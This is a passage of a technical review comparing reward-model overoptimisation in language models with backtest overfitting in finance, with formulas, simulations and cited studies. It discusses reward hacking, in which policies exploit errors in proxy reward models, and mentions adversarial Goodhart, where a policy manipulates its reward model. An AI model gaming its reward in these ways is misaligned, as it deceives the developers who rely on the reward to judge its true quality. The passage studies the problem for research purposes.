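The reinforcement learning formula fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n curve, fit them about as well. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact equation.

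Model size had a large effect. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest was more resistant. This is consistent with the weak effect of policy size in the earlier experiment, because in direct alignment the policy also acts as the reward model. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between how accurately a model ranked the comparisons and how good its summaries were. Unlike in the original design, people supplied the preferences and GPT-4 judged the outcome, so some of the decline may reflect disagreement between the two.

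Recent experiments have used larger gold reward models. Aouad and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter policy write 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts, which allowed best-of-n searches of up to 8 nats. The highest gold reward on each curve rose with the number of comparisons, even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels. In all four prompts whose gold reward distributions they examined, the tail of bad responses was longer than the tail of good ones, which leaves less to gain from searching than a normal distribution would.

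*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* finds the same divergence with a different kind of scorer, a language model that compares two short stories and picks the better one. Its gold judge has 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit votes. The proxy judges have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and were trained on the gold judge's verdicts. Policies are rated on the Elo system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. In one run, between training steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from the proxy judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its rating from the gold judge fell from 803 to 502. From these ratings, the proxy judge would be expected to prefer the later policy's stories 72% of the time, and the gold judge the earlier policy's 85% of the time. Gold ratings could move by 75 points or more in ten steps, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

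Held-out accuracy was a poor predictor of which judge would produce the better policy. Judges trained to reason before answering agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered immediately. Yet policies trained against the reasoning judges reached a lower peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. They also lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained against the other judges. In another case, a judge saved partway through its training, with 79% accuracy, produced a better policy than the final version, with 82%.

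With reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130, the 4-billion-parameter one at about step 320, and the smaller ones near the end of training. Gao's two policies peaked at similar distances, but those distances were measured in KL divergence, not training steps, so the results do not strictly conflict. The weakest KL control tested in these experiments gave the highest gold rating. This would make sense if the control acts like early stopping and the more tightly controlled runs stopped short of their peak.

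None of the gold scorers is a perfect substitute for people. The gold judge of stories agreed with 79% of held-out Reddit votes, and the gold reward model in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) agreed with 75% of human preferences about summaries and assistant responses. If the proxy and gold scorers share an error, search can exploit it without lowering the gold reward. In one story-writing run, the checkpoint with the highest gold rating began 94% of its outputs with the same line. Curves of gold reward may therefore understate the harm from overoptimisation.

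The peaks that Aouad and colleagues and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* report are also slightly too high, because both papers used the same evaluation data to find each peak and to measure its value.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* also describes the reverse of a single hump, called "reward grokking", in which gold reward falls first and rises later. The paper shows that best-of-n can never lower the average of a quantity that increases with proxy reward. Gold reward can therefore fall only if, over some range, responses with higher proxy reward have lower gold reward on average.

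### Selected strategies on later data

An investor has no gold reward to query and must wait for new prices to test a strategy. In *All that glitters is not gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) compared backtests with later performance for 888 algorithms written by users of Quantopian, an online platform for building trading strategies. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Algorithms that users had backtested more often also fell further short of their backtest results, which is rare direct evidence linking the shortfall to the amount of search.

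The 2.5% figure understates how useful backtests are, because the later records were short. The study required only six months of later data, and a Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4. If the strategies' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even knowing every true value would explain only 11% of the variation in Sharpe ratios measured over six months.

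Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez studied products that investors could buy. According to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017), they began with about 3,000 "alternative beta" strategies, which trade by fixed rules, and kept the 215 distinct ones with enough data. The backtests covered 10.7 years on average and the live records 4.6 years. Only 18 strategies had a higher Sharpe ratio live than in the backtest, and 65 had a negative live ratio. The median fall in Sharpe ratio was 73%, according to the abstract reproduced in Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016). LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports a median Sharpe ratio of 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live.

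The formula for the expected maximum can be used to estimate how much search could produce such a fall. Over 10.7 years, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 0.31, so the difference of 0.89 is 2.9 standard errors. We would expect a difference that large from the luckiest of about 300 independent trials, all with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.31. A bank could easily try that many versions of a rule. This does not show that the banks did so, because a strategy might also earn less after its launch for reasons other than selection luck.

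### Luck, competition and timing

A profitable strategy can stop working because other investors copy it. Their purchases push up the prices of the stocks it buys, and the profit shrinks. In that case the backtest may have been accurate about the past.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, found a way to separate this effect from luck. They collected 97 predictors from 80 published studies. Each predictor was a company characteristic, such as size or recent return, that the original researchers had linked to later stock returns. For most predictors, they formed a portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and sold short the fifth with the lowest. They compared returns in three periods: the original study's sample, the gap between that sample's end and publication (56 months on average), and the period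 after publication.

The average monthly return was 0.58% in the original samples, 0.40% between the end of the sample and publication, and 0.26% after publication. In a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier record, returns fell by 26% in the period between sample and publication, and were 58% below the original level after publication. Selection luck should disappear as soon as the sample ends, while most investors learn of a predictor only when it is published. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as an upper limit on selection luck and other statistical biases, since some traders will have heard of the result early. They attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to trading prompted by publication.

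Other evidence supports this reading. After publication, returns were higher for predictors concentrated in stocks that are risky or expensive to trade, where copying is harder. But in the first twelve months after the sample ended, returns were as high as before, and they did not drop until later in the gap. If the drop were due only to luck in the original sample, it should have appeared as soon as the sample ended. Either some of the 26% is also due to traders learning about the predictors, or a single year of returns is too noisy to tell.

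In other data, overfitting is harder to separate from the effect of investors copying published strategies. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* reports that the year of publication explains 30% of the variation in how much the Sharpe ratios of published strategies fall, with recent ones falling more. The paper notes that either effect could explain this, since researchers may have overfitted more in later years, and more money may have been waiting to copy their results.

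A fixed reward model has no direct counterpart to market competition. A response with a gold reward of 0.5 keeps that reward however many developers optimise against the model. In these experiments, the whole gap between proxy and gold comes from errors in the proxy, whereas the 73% fall for bank products reflects both such errors and real changes in the market. McLean and Pontiff's 26% fall is the closer comparison, although it describes academic predictors rather than products that banks chose to sell.

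*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) identifies a further cause. It covers 1,726 strategies marketed by ten institutions between 2009 and 2025. With returns scaled to a volatility of 10% a year, performance fell by 2.1 to 3.1 percentage points after launch, or 0.2 to 0.3 on the Sharpe ratio. When Liu measured each strategy against the average of others of the same type, such as momentum strategies, backtest performance barely predicted later performance. Strategies launched after their type had done unusually well fell by over four percentage points more than those launched after it had done unusually badly.

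This is still selection on luck, but here a whole type of strategy has been lucky, and the institution exploits that by choosing when to launch. Counting the versions of a rule that someone tried would not reveal this selection. The closest parallel in a reward model is an error that inflates the scores of a whole class of responses, such as long ones.

### A gap at one point and a whole curve

Most of the finance studies measure the gap between backtested and later performance at a single amount of search, which is however much the researcher or bank happened to do. For a reward model, this corresponds to the vertical gap between the proxy and gold curves at one value of $n$, whereas overoptimisation concerns only the gold curve.

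In the additive model with normal noise, more trials widen the gap but still improve the choice, so a large gap does not imply that the search went too far. A 73% fall in the Sharpe ratio could come from a search that improved the choice, a search among worthless strategies, or a search that made the choice worse.

Telling these apart would require knowing which strategies the same investor would have chosen after 10, 100 and 1,000 trials, and how each later performed. Even with a record of those choices, there would be only one later market history to test them on. If two unrelated strategies have true Sharpe ratios that differ by 0.2, it takes about 200 years of returns for that difference to equal two standard errors. Gao and colleagues did not have to wait for new data because they could query a gold model.

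In finance, the closest evidence to a curve of performance against search is that algorithms with more backtests fell further short of their backtest results, as did more complex strategies in the study of bank products. The most complex strategies lost 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest, according to Mathematical Investor. Both results describe only the gap between backtested and later performance, so a strategy that loses a larger share of a higher backtest score may still be the better investment.

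## How much search a given amount of data supports

More data allows more search in both fields, but at very different rates. In finance, the number of strategies a researcher can compare before luck produces an impressive backtest grows exponentially with the years of data. In the closest result for reward models, the number of responses worth sampling grows only in proportion to the number of preference comparisons.

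### The minimum backtest length

Let $m_N$ be the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. With $y$ years of data, the best of $N$ independent worthless strategies has an expected Sharpe ratio of about $m_N/\sqrt{y}$. Suppose that an investor would be impressed by a Sharpe ratio of $S$. Setting the two equal and solving for $y$ gives what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length:

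$$y_{\min} \approx \left(\frac{m_N}{S}\right)^2 < \frac{2\ln N}{S^2}.$$

The inequality holds because $m_N$ is always below $\sqrt{2\ln N}$.

For 45 strategies, $m_N$ is about 2.24, and its square is 5.0. A researcher with five years of data can therefore try about 45 independent, worthless strategies before the best one's expected Sharpe ratio in the backtest reaches 1. With two years, the number is seven. A rule with seven on–off settings has 128 versions, which would need 6.8 years of data if they were independent. The simpler bound is stricter than necessary for searches this small, allowing only 12 trials in five years.

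By the same formula, the permitted $\ln N$ grows roughly in proportion to $y$. Going from five years to ten raises the limit from 45 strategies to about 700. The target matters even more, because the formula squares it. With five years of data, a researcher looking for a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 can try only four strategies, while one looking for 2 can try more than 20,000.

Searching up to the limit is not safe, because at that point the best worthless strategy reaches the target on average by luck alone. At 45 trials, the probability of finding a worthless strategy with a backtested Sharpe ratio of 1 is about 44%, so Bailey and colleagues overstate the risk when they write that a researcher who goes beyond 45 is "almost guaranteed" to find one. Keeping the probability to 5% would mean stopping after four trials. They also describe the minimum backtest length as necessary but not sufficient,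 since a longer backtest can still be overfitted.

### A limit set by the number of comparisons

Given $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, Aouad and colleagues find that the most any policy can raise gold reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$. More search therefore helps until $K$ reaches about $\log M$, and beyond that only more comparisons help.

Their model has a large pool of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent normal draws with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The developers choose $M$ pairs to compare before they know the rewards or the prompt. They then see the labels and the prompt, and pick a relevant response. The starting policy picks without any information about rewards, so it earns $\mu$ on average. The gain $\Delta$ of any other policy over this satisfies

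$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The part with $K$ is the square-root bound on how far a policy can raise a score, applied to the gold reward itself. The bound holds here because the starting policy ignores rewards, so the gold reward of its choice has the normal tails the bound requires.

The part with $M$ comes from counting. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. Since rewards are independent, the labels carry no information about any other response, whose expected gold reward stays at $\mu$. Any gain must come from responses that are both labelled and relevant. Even a policy that knew their gold rewards exactly could gain no more than the average of

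$$Z = \max\left(0,\ \text{the largest } R_i-\mu \text{ among labelled, relevant responses}\right),$$

where $R_i$ is the gold reward of response $i$ and the zero allows for choosing an unlabelled response. The simple bound on the best of $N$ backtests came from replacing the exponential of a maximum with a sum of exponentials, and the same step works for $Z$. The sum has at most $2pM$ terms on average for the labelled, relevant responses, plus one for the zero. So $1+2pM$ takes the place of $N$, and the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. The difference lies in what the maximum means. Among worthless strategies it is pure luck, whereas here it is a real gain, limited by how many responses the developers know anything about.

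Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this bound. They take $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, rounded down, and compare every pair, which gives a complete ranking of those responses. With $M = 300{,}000$ comparisons, they can rank 774 responses. Because $\log\sqrt{2M}$ is half of $\log 2M$, the gain falls short of the upper bound by a factor of about $\sqrt2$ when both budgets are large. Random labelling errors do not change the rate, because with enough comparisons, ranking responses by their share of wins is still almost correct.

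However, the construction uses a starting policy that draws from the labelled responses whenever one is relevant. A real language model mostly writes new responses. In the theoretical model, the labels would give no information about those, so taken literally it predicts no gain from optimising over them. It allows for generalisation only through $p$, which Aouad and colleagues call a stylised measure of how much the relevant responses to different prompts overlap.

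In the theorem's construction, raising $K$ past the limit wastes search but does not lower the expected gold reward. The proxy is the average gold reward given the labels, so any policy that raises the expected proxy raises the expected gold reward by the same amount. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing $K$ in line with $\log(pM)$ and warn that a faster increase risks overoptimisation, but that risk must come from errors that their construction leaves out.

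### How well the law fits

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a chatbot comparison site, about a third of them on coding. They split each prompt's responses into 300 pairs and had the 70-billion-parameter gold model label them. The proxies were language models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached on the 128 test prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192. They also tried reweighting the sampled responses by the exponential of their proxy reward, an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

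They then fitted the peak gain with the curve $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$. Across proxy sizes and search methods, the curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation with error-free labels and 95% to 96% with noisy labels. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels and best-of-n, the fits compare as follows.

| Curve fitted to the peak gain | Variation explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
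| $a+b\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $a+b\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $a+bM$ | 0.571 |

These results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but they are much weaker evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$. This is because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ departs from a straight line in $\log M$ by at most 4% of its total rise. Statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies with error-free labels, but could not separate the two curves for the smallest. Because $a$ and $b$ are free parameters, the fit tests only the shape of the curve, not the size of the gain that the theory predicts.

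Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, so 600 comparisons covered two prompts and 300,000 covered all 1,000. They also trained in batches of 600 with a single pass through the data, so the reward model received one parameter update on the smallest dataset and 500 on the largest. Part of the rise may therefore come from more varied prompts or more training. More training may matter less, since extra passes over the same comparisons did not help in the experiment by Gao and colleagues.

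Aouad and colleagues plot complete best-of-n curves for four dataset sizes, but they fit only the height of the peaks and do not estimate the KL divergence at which each occurs. Their experiment therefore supports the predicted effect of data on the best achievable reward, but provides little evidence about where gold reward flattens or falls. The advice to raise $K$ in line with $\log M$ rests mainly on the theory.

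### Why the two rates differ

Extending a backtest from five years to ten raises the permitted $\log N$ by about 2.8, whereas doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful KL divergence by at most 0.69 nats. Raising it by 2.8 nats would take about 16 times as many comparisons.

The backtest formula limits apparent gains from luck, while the reward formula limits real improvement. In the additive model with normal noise, the winner's expected true Sharpe ratio keeps rising with $N$ even with one year of data, as long as strategies differ in skill. The years of data determine how much of the apparent gain is real, but they don't limit how much search is useful.

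One possible explanation is that each day of returns can be used to score every strategy, including ones nobody has thought of yet, while each comparison labels only two responses. Neither group of researchers draws this inference, but a known result on learning from partial feedback supports it. In *From Bandits to Experts*, Mannor and Shamir (2011) consider a learner who picks one of $k$ options in each of $T$ rounds. The learner's regret is the total reward of the best single option minus the learner's own total. If the learner sees the rewards of all $k$ options after every round, they can keep regret to about $\sqrt{T\log k}$. If they see only the reward of the option they chose, regret grows to about $\sqrt{kT}$.

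Dividing by $T$ gives the average loss per round. To keep that loss at $\varepsilon$, a learner who sees every option's reward in each round can handle $k$ options, where $\log k \approx \varepsilon^2T$. A learner who sees only one reward per round can handle only $k \approx \varepsilon^2T$ options, so $\log k$ grows with $\log T$. The same two rates appear in backtests and reward models. The parallel is imperfect because Mannor and Shamir's learner chooses what to observe as it goes, whereas developers usually collect comparisons in advance.

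Mannor and Shamir also cover cases in between, where seeing one option's reward reveals something about others. For example, a user who clicks on an advertisement for a holiday in Hawaii would probably have clicked on a similar one. The effective number of options is then roughly the size of the largest group whose members reveal nothing about one another. For reward models, the central assumption is therefore that what the model learns from labelled responses generalises to unlabelled ones.

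The useful KL divergence can still grow with $\log M$ when rewards are not all independent. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyse a related model of an agent pursuing a misspecified objective. Because independent rewards rule out learning about one outcome from another, they add a version in which outcomes form clusters, with equal rewards inside a cluster and independent rewards between clusters. If Aouad and colleagues' model were changed in the same way, each comparison would inform the developers about two clusters instead of two responses. This would raise $p$, because a whole cluster is more likely to contain something relevant, but the useful KL divergence would still grow with $\log M$ until the comparisons had covered every cluster.

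Generalisation through shared features has a much larger effect. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that gold reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the response. Every comparison then helps estimate weights that apply to all responses, much as one day of returns helps evaluate every trading strategy. They show that the error in the estimated reward shrinks as $\sqrt{d/M}$ in the directions that the comparisons cover. If the errors also have normal tails across the starting policy's responses, the square-root KL bound limits the overestimate to roughly $\sqrt{2K}\cdot\sqrt{d/M}$, up to a constant. For a fixed overestimate, developers could then increase $K$ in proportion to $M/d$, the same rate as in finance.

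The condition about tails is essential. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which always picking the highest-scoring response falls short of the best by at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons the developers collect. This can happen because the data can cover some responses poorly even when the reward model is accurate on the rest.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far best-of-n falls short of a better policy when developers know only the average size of the reward model's errors. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the reward model's root mean squared error on the starting policy's responses. The bound has two parts. One shrinks roughly as $1/n$, because more samples are more likely to include a good response. The other grows as $\varepsilon\sqrt n$, because more samples are also more likely to include a badly overrated one.

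Suppose that a reward model's root-mean-square error is $\varepsilon=0.1$. The model might be exactly right on 99% of responses and overrate the other 1% by one point. A single sample would rarely be overrated, but a best-of-100 search would include at least one overrated response 63% of the time. If the errors were instead normally distributed around zero with the same root-mean-square size, a one-point overestimate would be ten standard deviations out, and no practical search would find one.

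The best $n$ balances the two parts of the bound and is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. If $\varepsilon^2$ falls as $1/M$, the best $n$ grows as $M^{1/3}$ and the useful KL divergence grows as a third of $\log M$. The useful KL divergence can therefore grow logarithmically with $M$ even when every comparison improves the whole reward model, provided that the remaining errors are concentrated in rare responses.

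The labelling explanation is therefore sufficient in Aouad and colleagues' theory, but probably not for their experiment. None of the 128 test prompts appeared in the training data, so every gain in gold reward depended on generalisation. A similar curve could also arise because best-of-8,192 cannot gain more than it would by selecting on gold reward itself. As the reward model improved and the gain approached that limit, peak reward would rise quickly at first and then more slowly, whether or not unlabelled responses were the bottleneck.

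### Setting a search budget

An investor who has a target score and an accurate count of independent trials can use the minimum backtest length to check whether a backtest is long enough to take seriously. Bailey and colleagues note that researchers almost never report that count. The investor also can't use the formula to decide when to stop searching, because another trial may improve the choice of strategy even as it raises the score that luck could produce.

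The reward law is more useful to a developer for estimating how much further optimisation extra data supports than for setting an absolute limit. Ten times as many comparisons would support about 2.3 more nats, which in best-of-n means ten times as many samples. The absolute limit depends on $p$, which nobody knows for a real reward model. With 300,000 comparisons, $\log(1+2pM)$ is 13.3 nats if $p=1$, or about 1.6 million samples in best-of-n. If $p$ is one in a thousand, it is 6.4 nats, or about 1,600 samples. A limit in nats for best-of-n is also a poor guide to the limit for reinforcement learning.

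A developer who has trained reward models on several amounts of data can fit $a$ and $b$ and estimate how much more labels would help. If the fitted shape continued to hold, going from 300,000 comparisons to three million would add about 30% as much as going from 600 to 300,000 did. This predicts the height of the peak, but finding its position would still require measuring gold reward at several levels of search. Even then, the average may be a poor guide to individual prompts. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know where best-of-n starts to do harm on a given prompt.

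## Why true performance can fall instead of levelling off

Independent normal noise never makes gold reward fall, but noise that is related to quality can. If the proxy is $X+Z$, with gold reward $X$ and error $Z$ jointly normal, the slope of gold reward on proxy reward is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Cov}(X,Z)}{\operatorname{Var}(X+Z)},$$

which is negative if the reward model overrates bad responses strongly enough. The relation is still a straight line, however, so gold reward would fall from the second sample onwards. To get a rise followed by a fall, the relation has to bend, so that a higher proxy reward means a better response over most of the range and a worse one near the top.

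### Compensation effects in backtests

Bailey and colleagues show how searching over backtests can reduce later performance as well as fail to improve it. In their first, harmless case, each of 1,000 strategies is a random walk of 1,000 steps drawn from a standard normal distribution. They pick the strategy that does best over the first 500 steps and follow it over the other 500. Its Sharpe ratio is about 1.7 in the first half and averages zero in the second, the same as for a strategy picked at random.

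They then subtract each path's average step from all its steps, so that every path ends where it began. Now the strategies with the best first halves have the worst second halves. This is pure arithmetic. If a fraction $\delta$ of the steps is in-sample, the averages must satisfy

$$\delta\,\mu_{\text{in}} + (1-\delta)\,\mu_{\text{out}} = \mu,$$

and when every strategy has the same $\mu$, a higher $\mu_{\text{in}}$ forces a lower $\mu_{\text{out}}$. With equal halves and $\mu=0$, the second half exactly cancels the first. The profit of such a path after 500 steps has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000}/2$, or 15.8. The best of ten strategies therefore gains 24 on average and then loses 24, while the best of 1,000 gains 51 and loses 51.

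No investor could recentre a path this way, because doing so uses the second half of the data to alter the first. The simulation therefore shows only that losses follow if something forces every strategy to the same total, not that searching causes losses. The same arithmetic contributes to the negative slopes researchers find when they split one fixed record into halves for cross-validation.

In a second simulation, gains fade gradually. Let $m_\tau$ be a strategy's cumulative profit after $\tau$ steps, and suppose that

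$$m_\tau = \varphi\, m_{\tau-1} + \varepsilon_\tau, \qquad \varphi = 0.995,$$

where $\varepsilon_\tau$ is a standard normal draw. On average, a fraction $\varphi^k$ of any accumulated profit remains after $k$ steps, so half of it disappears in $-\ln 2/\ln\varphi$, or about 138 steps. For strategies that start at zero, cumulative profit after 500 steps has a standard deviation of about 10, which puts the best of 1,000 about 32 ahead. Over the next 500 steps it gives back about 30 of this on average. A correction for selection luck that assumed independent returns would predict a future profit of zero.

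Bailey and colleagues state this result as a rule that the strategy with the better in-sample Sharpe ratio always has the worse one out of sample. Their proof covers only expected changes, so new shocks can break the rule for any particular pair of strategies. They suggest several reasons why good performance might reverse in real markets, including crowded trades, bursting bubbles and changes in the flow of money. They note that serial correlation is common in hedge fund performance, but their result requires a specific kind, in which accumulated profits reverse. If good returns tended to follow good returns, the in-sample winner would keep some of its lead.

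Their conclusion that a good backtest is a sign of future losses therefore applies only to strategies whose gains reverse. It is too strong as a general rule, since most of the bank products that Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez studied still had a positive Sharpe ratio after launch.

A response has no second half in which to lose its gold reward, so the nearest counterpart to a fixed total is a limit on what one response can contain. In a 200-word answer, for example, words spent on a friendly tone leave less room for facts. If the reward model scores only tone, searching for higher-scoring answers will eventually replace facts with friendly wording. Gao and colleagues compare their results to a theoretical model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in which a proxy that omits relevant features can lead to unlimited losses.

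### Responses unlike the training data

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways that optimising a measure can fail. Gao and colleagues use two of these to interpret the gold reward curves. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise, so the gain is smaller than the proxy suggests. Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relation that holds in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones.

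Their example of the extremal kind is answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, the reward model will score longer answers higher even beyond the point where extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues report that optimised policies in their other experiments produced very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a similar account, in which superficial signs of quality dominate the score once responses leave the training distribution.

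Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to be the main cause of the decline in gold reward and to account for most of $\beta$, the constant that bends their fitted curves downwards. They inferred this from the shape of the curves and did not measure how unusual the selected responses were.

In best-of-$n$, the same policy writes the candidate responses and the responses in the training comparisons, so the selected responses come from the training distribution but are rare in it. The 90,000 training comparisons contained up to 180,000 responses. Best-of-1,000 picks from roughly the top thousandth of responses to a prompt by proxy reward, and about 180 of the training responses would rank that high for their own prompts. At $n=60{,}000$, about three would. The reward model therefore has very little evidence about the responses that best-of-$n$ selects when $n$ is large. Reinforcement learning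 can go further and produce responses that the starting policy would almost never write.

A numerical example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* shows how few bad responses it takes. A policy has three possible responses to a prompt:

| Response | Probability | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

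The proxy gives 60% weight to true quality and 40% to a spurious feature that is strongest in C. On the policy's ordinary responses it looks excellent. Its correlation with true quality is 0.88, and it ranks 92% of random pairs of different responses correctly. But best-of-n picks C whenever C appears among the samples, which happens with probability $1-0.98^n$. The expected quality is therefore

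$$0.4 + 0.5\times0.98^n - 0.3\times0.49^n.$$

True performance rises from 0.74 with one sample to 0.84 with four, because B becomes less likely to win. It then falls, and from 19 samples onwards it is lower than with one sample.

Gao and colleagues also consider Manheim and Garrabrant's other two categories, causal and adversarial Goodhart. Causal Goodhart would apply if long answers tended to be better only because informative answers tend to be long. Making an answer longer would then not improve it, and would affect gold reward much as noise does. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when a policy manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their fitted curves might not hold for more capable ones.

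### Accurate models that lead to bad choices

The same problem arises wherever people use a fitted model both to choose a decision and to predict its benefit. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers that optimised decisions using historical data, and all but two relied on a fitted model to estimate the improvement. Common defences are that the model is accurate, that the data come from random assignment, and that separate samples were available for choosing the decision and evaluating it. The paper constructs an example in which all three hold and the predicted benefit is still entirely false.

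A decision maker picks a treatment level $t$ between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line from zero to a peak of $y_{\max}$ at $t=t_0$, then falls in a straight line to zero at $t=1$. The data consist of unlimited, noise-free observations at random values of $t$. The analyst fits a line through the origin, $\hat f(t)=\hat\beta t$, by least squares. Averaging over $t$ gives $E[t^2]=1/3$ and $E[t f(t)]=(1+t_0)y_{\max}/6$, where $f$ is the true outcome, so

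$$\hat\beta = \frac{E[t f(t)]}{E[t^2]} = \frac{(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon=1-t_0$, the mean squared error is $\varepsilon(4-\varepsilon)y_{\max}^2/12$, which becomes tiny as the peak moves towards 1.

Suppose $y_{\max}=100$ and $t_0=0.99$. The fitted line explains 96% of the variation in outcomes, with a typical error of about six points. Its highest prediction is 99.5, at $t=1$, where the true outcome is zero. Choosing a treatment at random would give an outcome of 50 on average. Splitting the data into separate samples doesn't help, because every sample gives the same line.

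True performance also rises and then falls in this example if the decision maker draws $n$ random treatment levels and keeps the one with the highest prediction. The table compares this example with the three responses above, with both on a scale from 0 to 100.

| $n$ | Three responses: expected quality | Treatment levels: expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 50 |
| 4 | 84 | 79 |
| 14 | 78 | 87 |
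| 100 | 47 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 10 |

The scores in both examples contain no random error. The proxy scores most candidates accurately but wrongly ranks a small group at the top, and a longer search is more likely to reach that group.

Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the sudden drop in outcomes near $t=1$ is artificial. They argue that decisions based on many variables leave more room for such errors, and test this with a simulation of assigning refugees to cities. They designed it so that no assignment rule could raise employment above the level from random assignment, yet the usual method produced estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates from real data range from 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't show that these published gains were false, and one of the research teams has since developed estimates that don't depend on a fitted model, which support a gain.

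Likewise, a second reward model trained on different comparisons offers no reassurance if it makes the same mistake as the first.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In these examples, the error depends on which response the search selects. Performance can also fall when the error is independent of quality, if very large errors are common enough. This can happen when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of it exceeding $z$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $z$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty does not protect against such errors.

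Their argument constructs a policy that exploits the tail. Take all responses whose error exceeds some large $z$, and raise their total probability to $c/z$. Because each has an error above $z$, this raises the average error by at least about $c$. The KL divergence is approximately

$$\frac{c}{z}\,\log\frac{c/z}{P(Z>z)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $z$, so the cost approaches zero as $z$ increases.

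Suppose $P(Z>z)=1/z^3$ for $z$ above 1, and take $c=10$ and $z=10{,}000$. The construction raises the probability of responses with error above $z$ from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. This raises the average error by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. If the error were sub-Gaussian, 0.02 nats could raise its average by at most 0.2 standard deviations. If $z$ is one million, the average error still rises by about 15, but the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. Increasing $c$ can raise the proxy reward by any desired amount.

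If gold reward has light tails, it also stays close to its starting level, because the policy hardly changes. Under any fixed KL penalty, some policies therefore have arbitrarily high proxy reward and no improvement in gold reward. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues note that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that a bounded reward would rule out the problem.

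They prove a related result for selecting all responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of gold reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average gold reward of the selected responses returns to its starting level as the threshold rises, because the highest scores come almost entirely from error. The average cannot fall below that level, because for any given error, a response with higher gold reward is more likely to pass the threshold. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a progression as tails become heavier, from a "weak" regime in which further optimisation is useless to a "strong" one in which it is harmful.

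Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 chatbot responses were approximately normal, and the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens were too. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The team also used optimisation to search for strings with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best string 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the starting policy, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The exploit in the theorem, by contrast, gains a large reward while staying close to the starting policy.

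The results are consistent with the square-root growth of proxy reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments. However, a sample of 16,000 responses gives little evidence about errors that occur once in a million. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of the reward rather than those of the error, although a light-tailed reward makes a heavy-tailed error unlikely.

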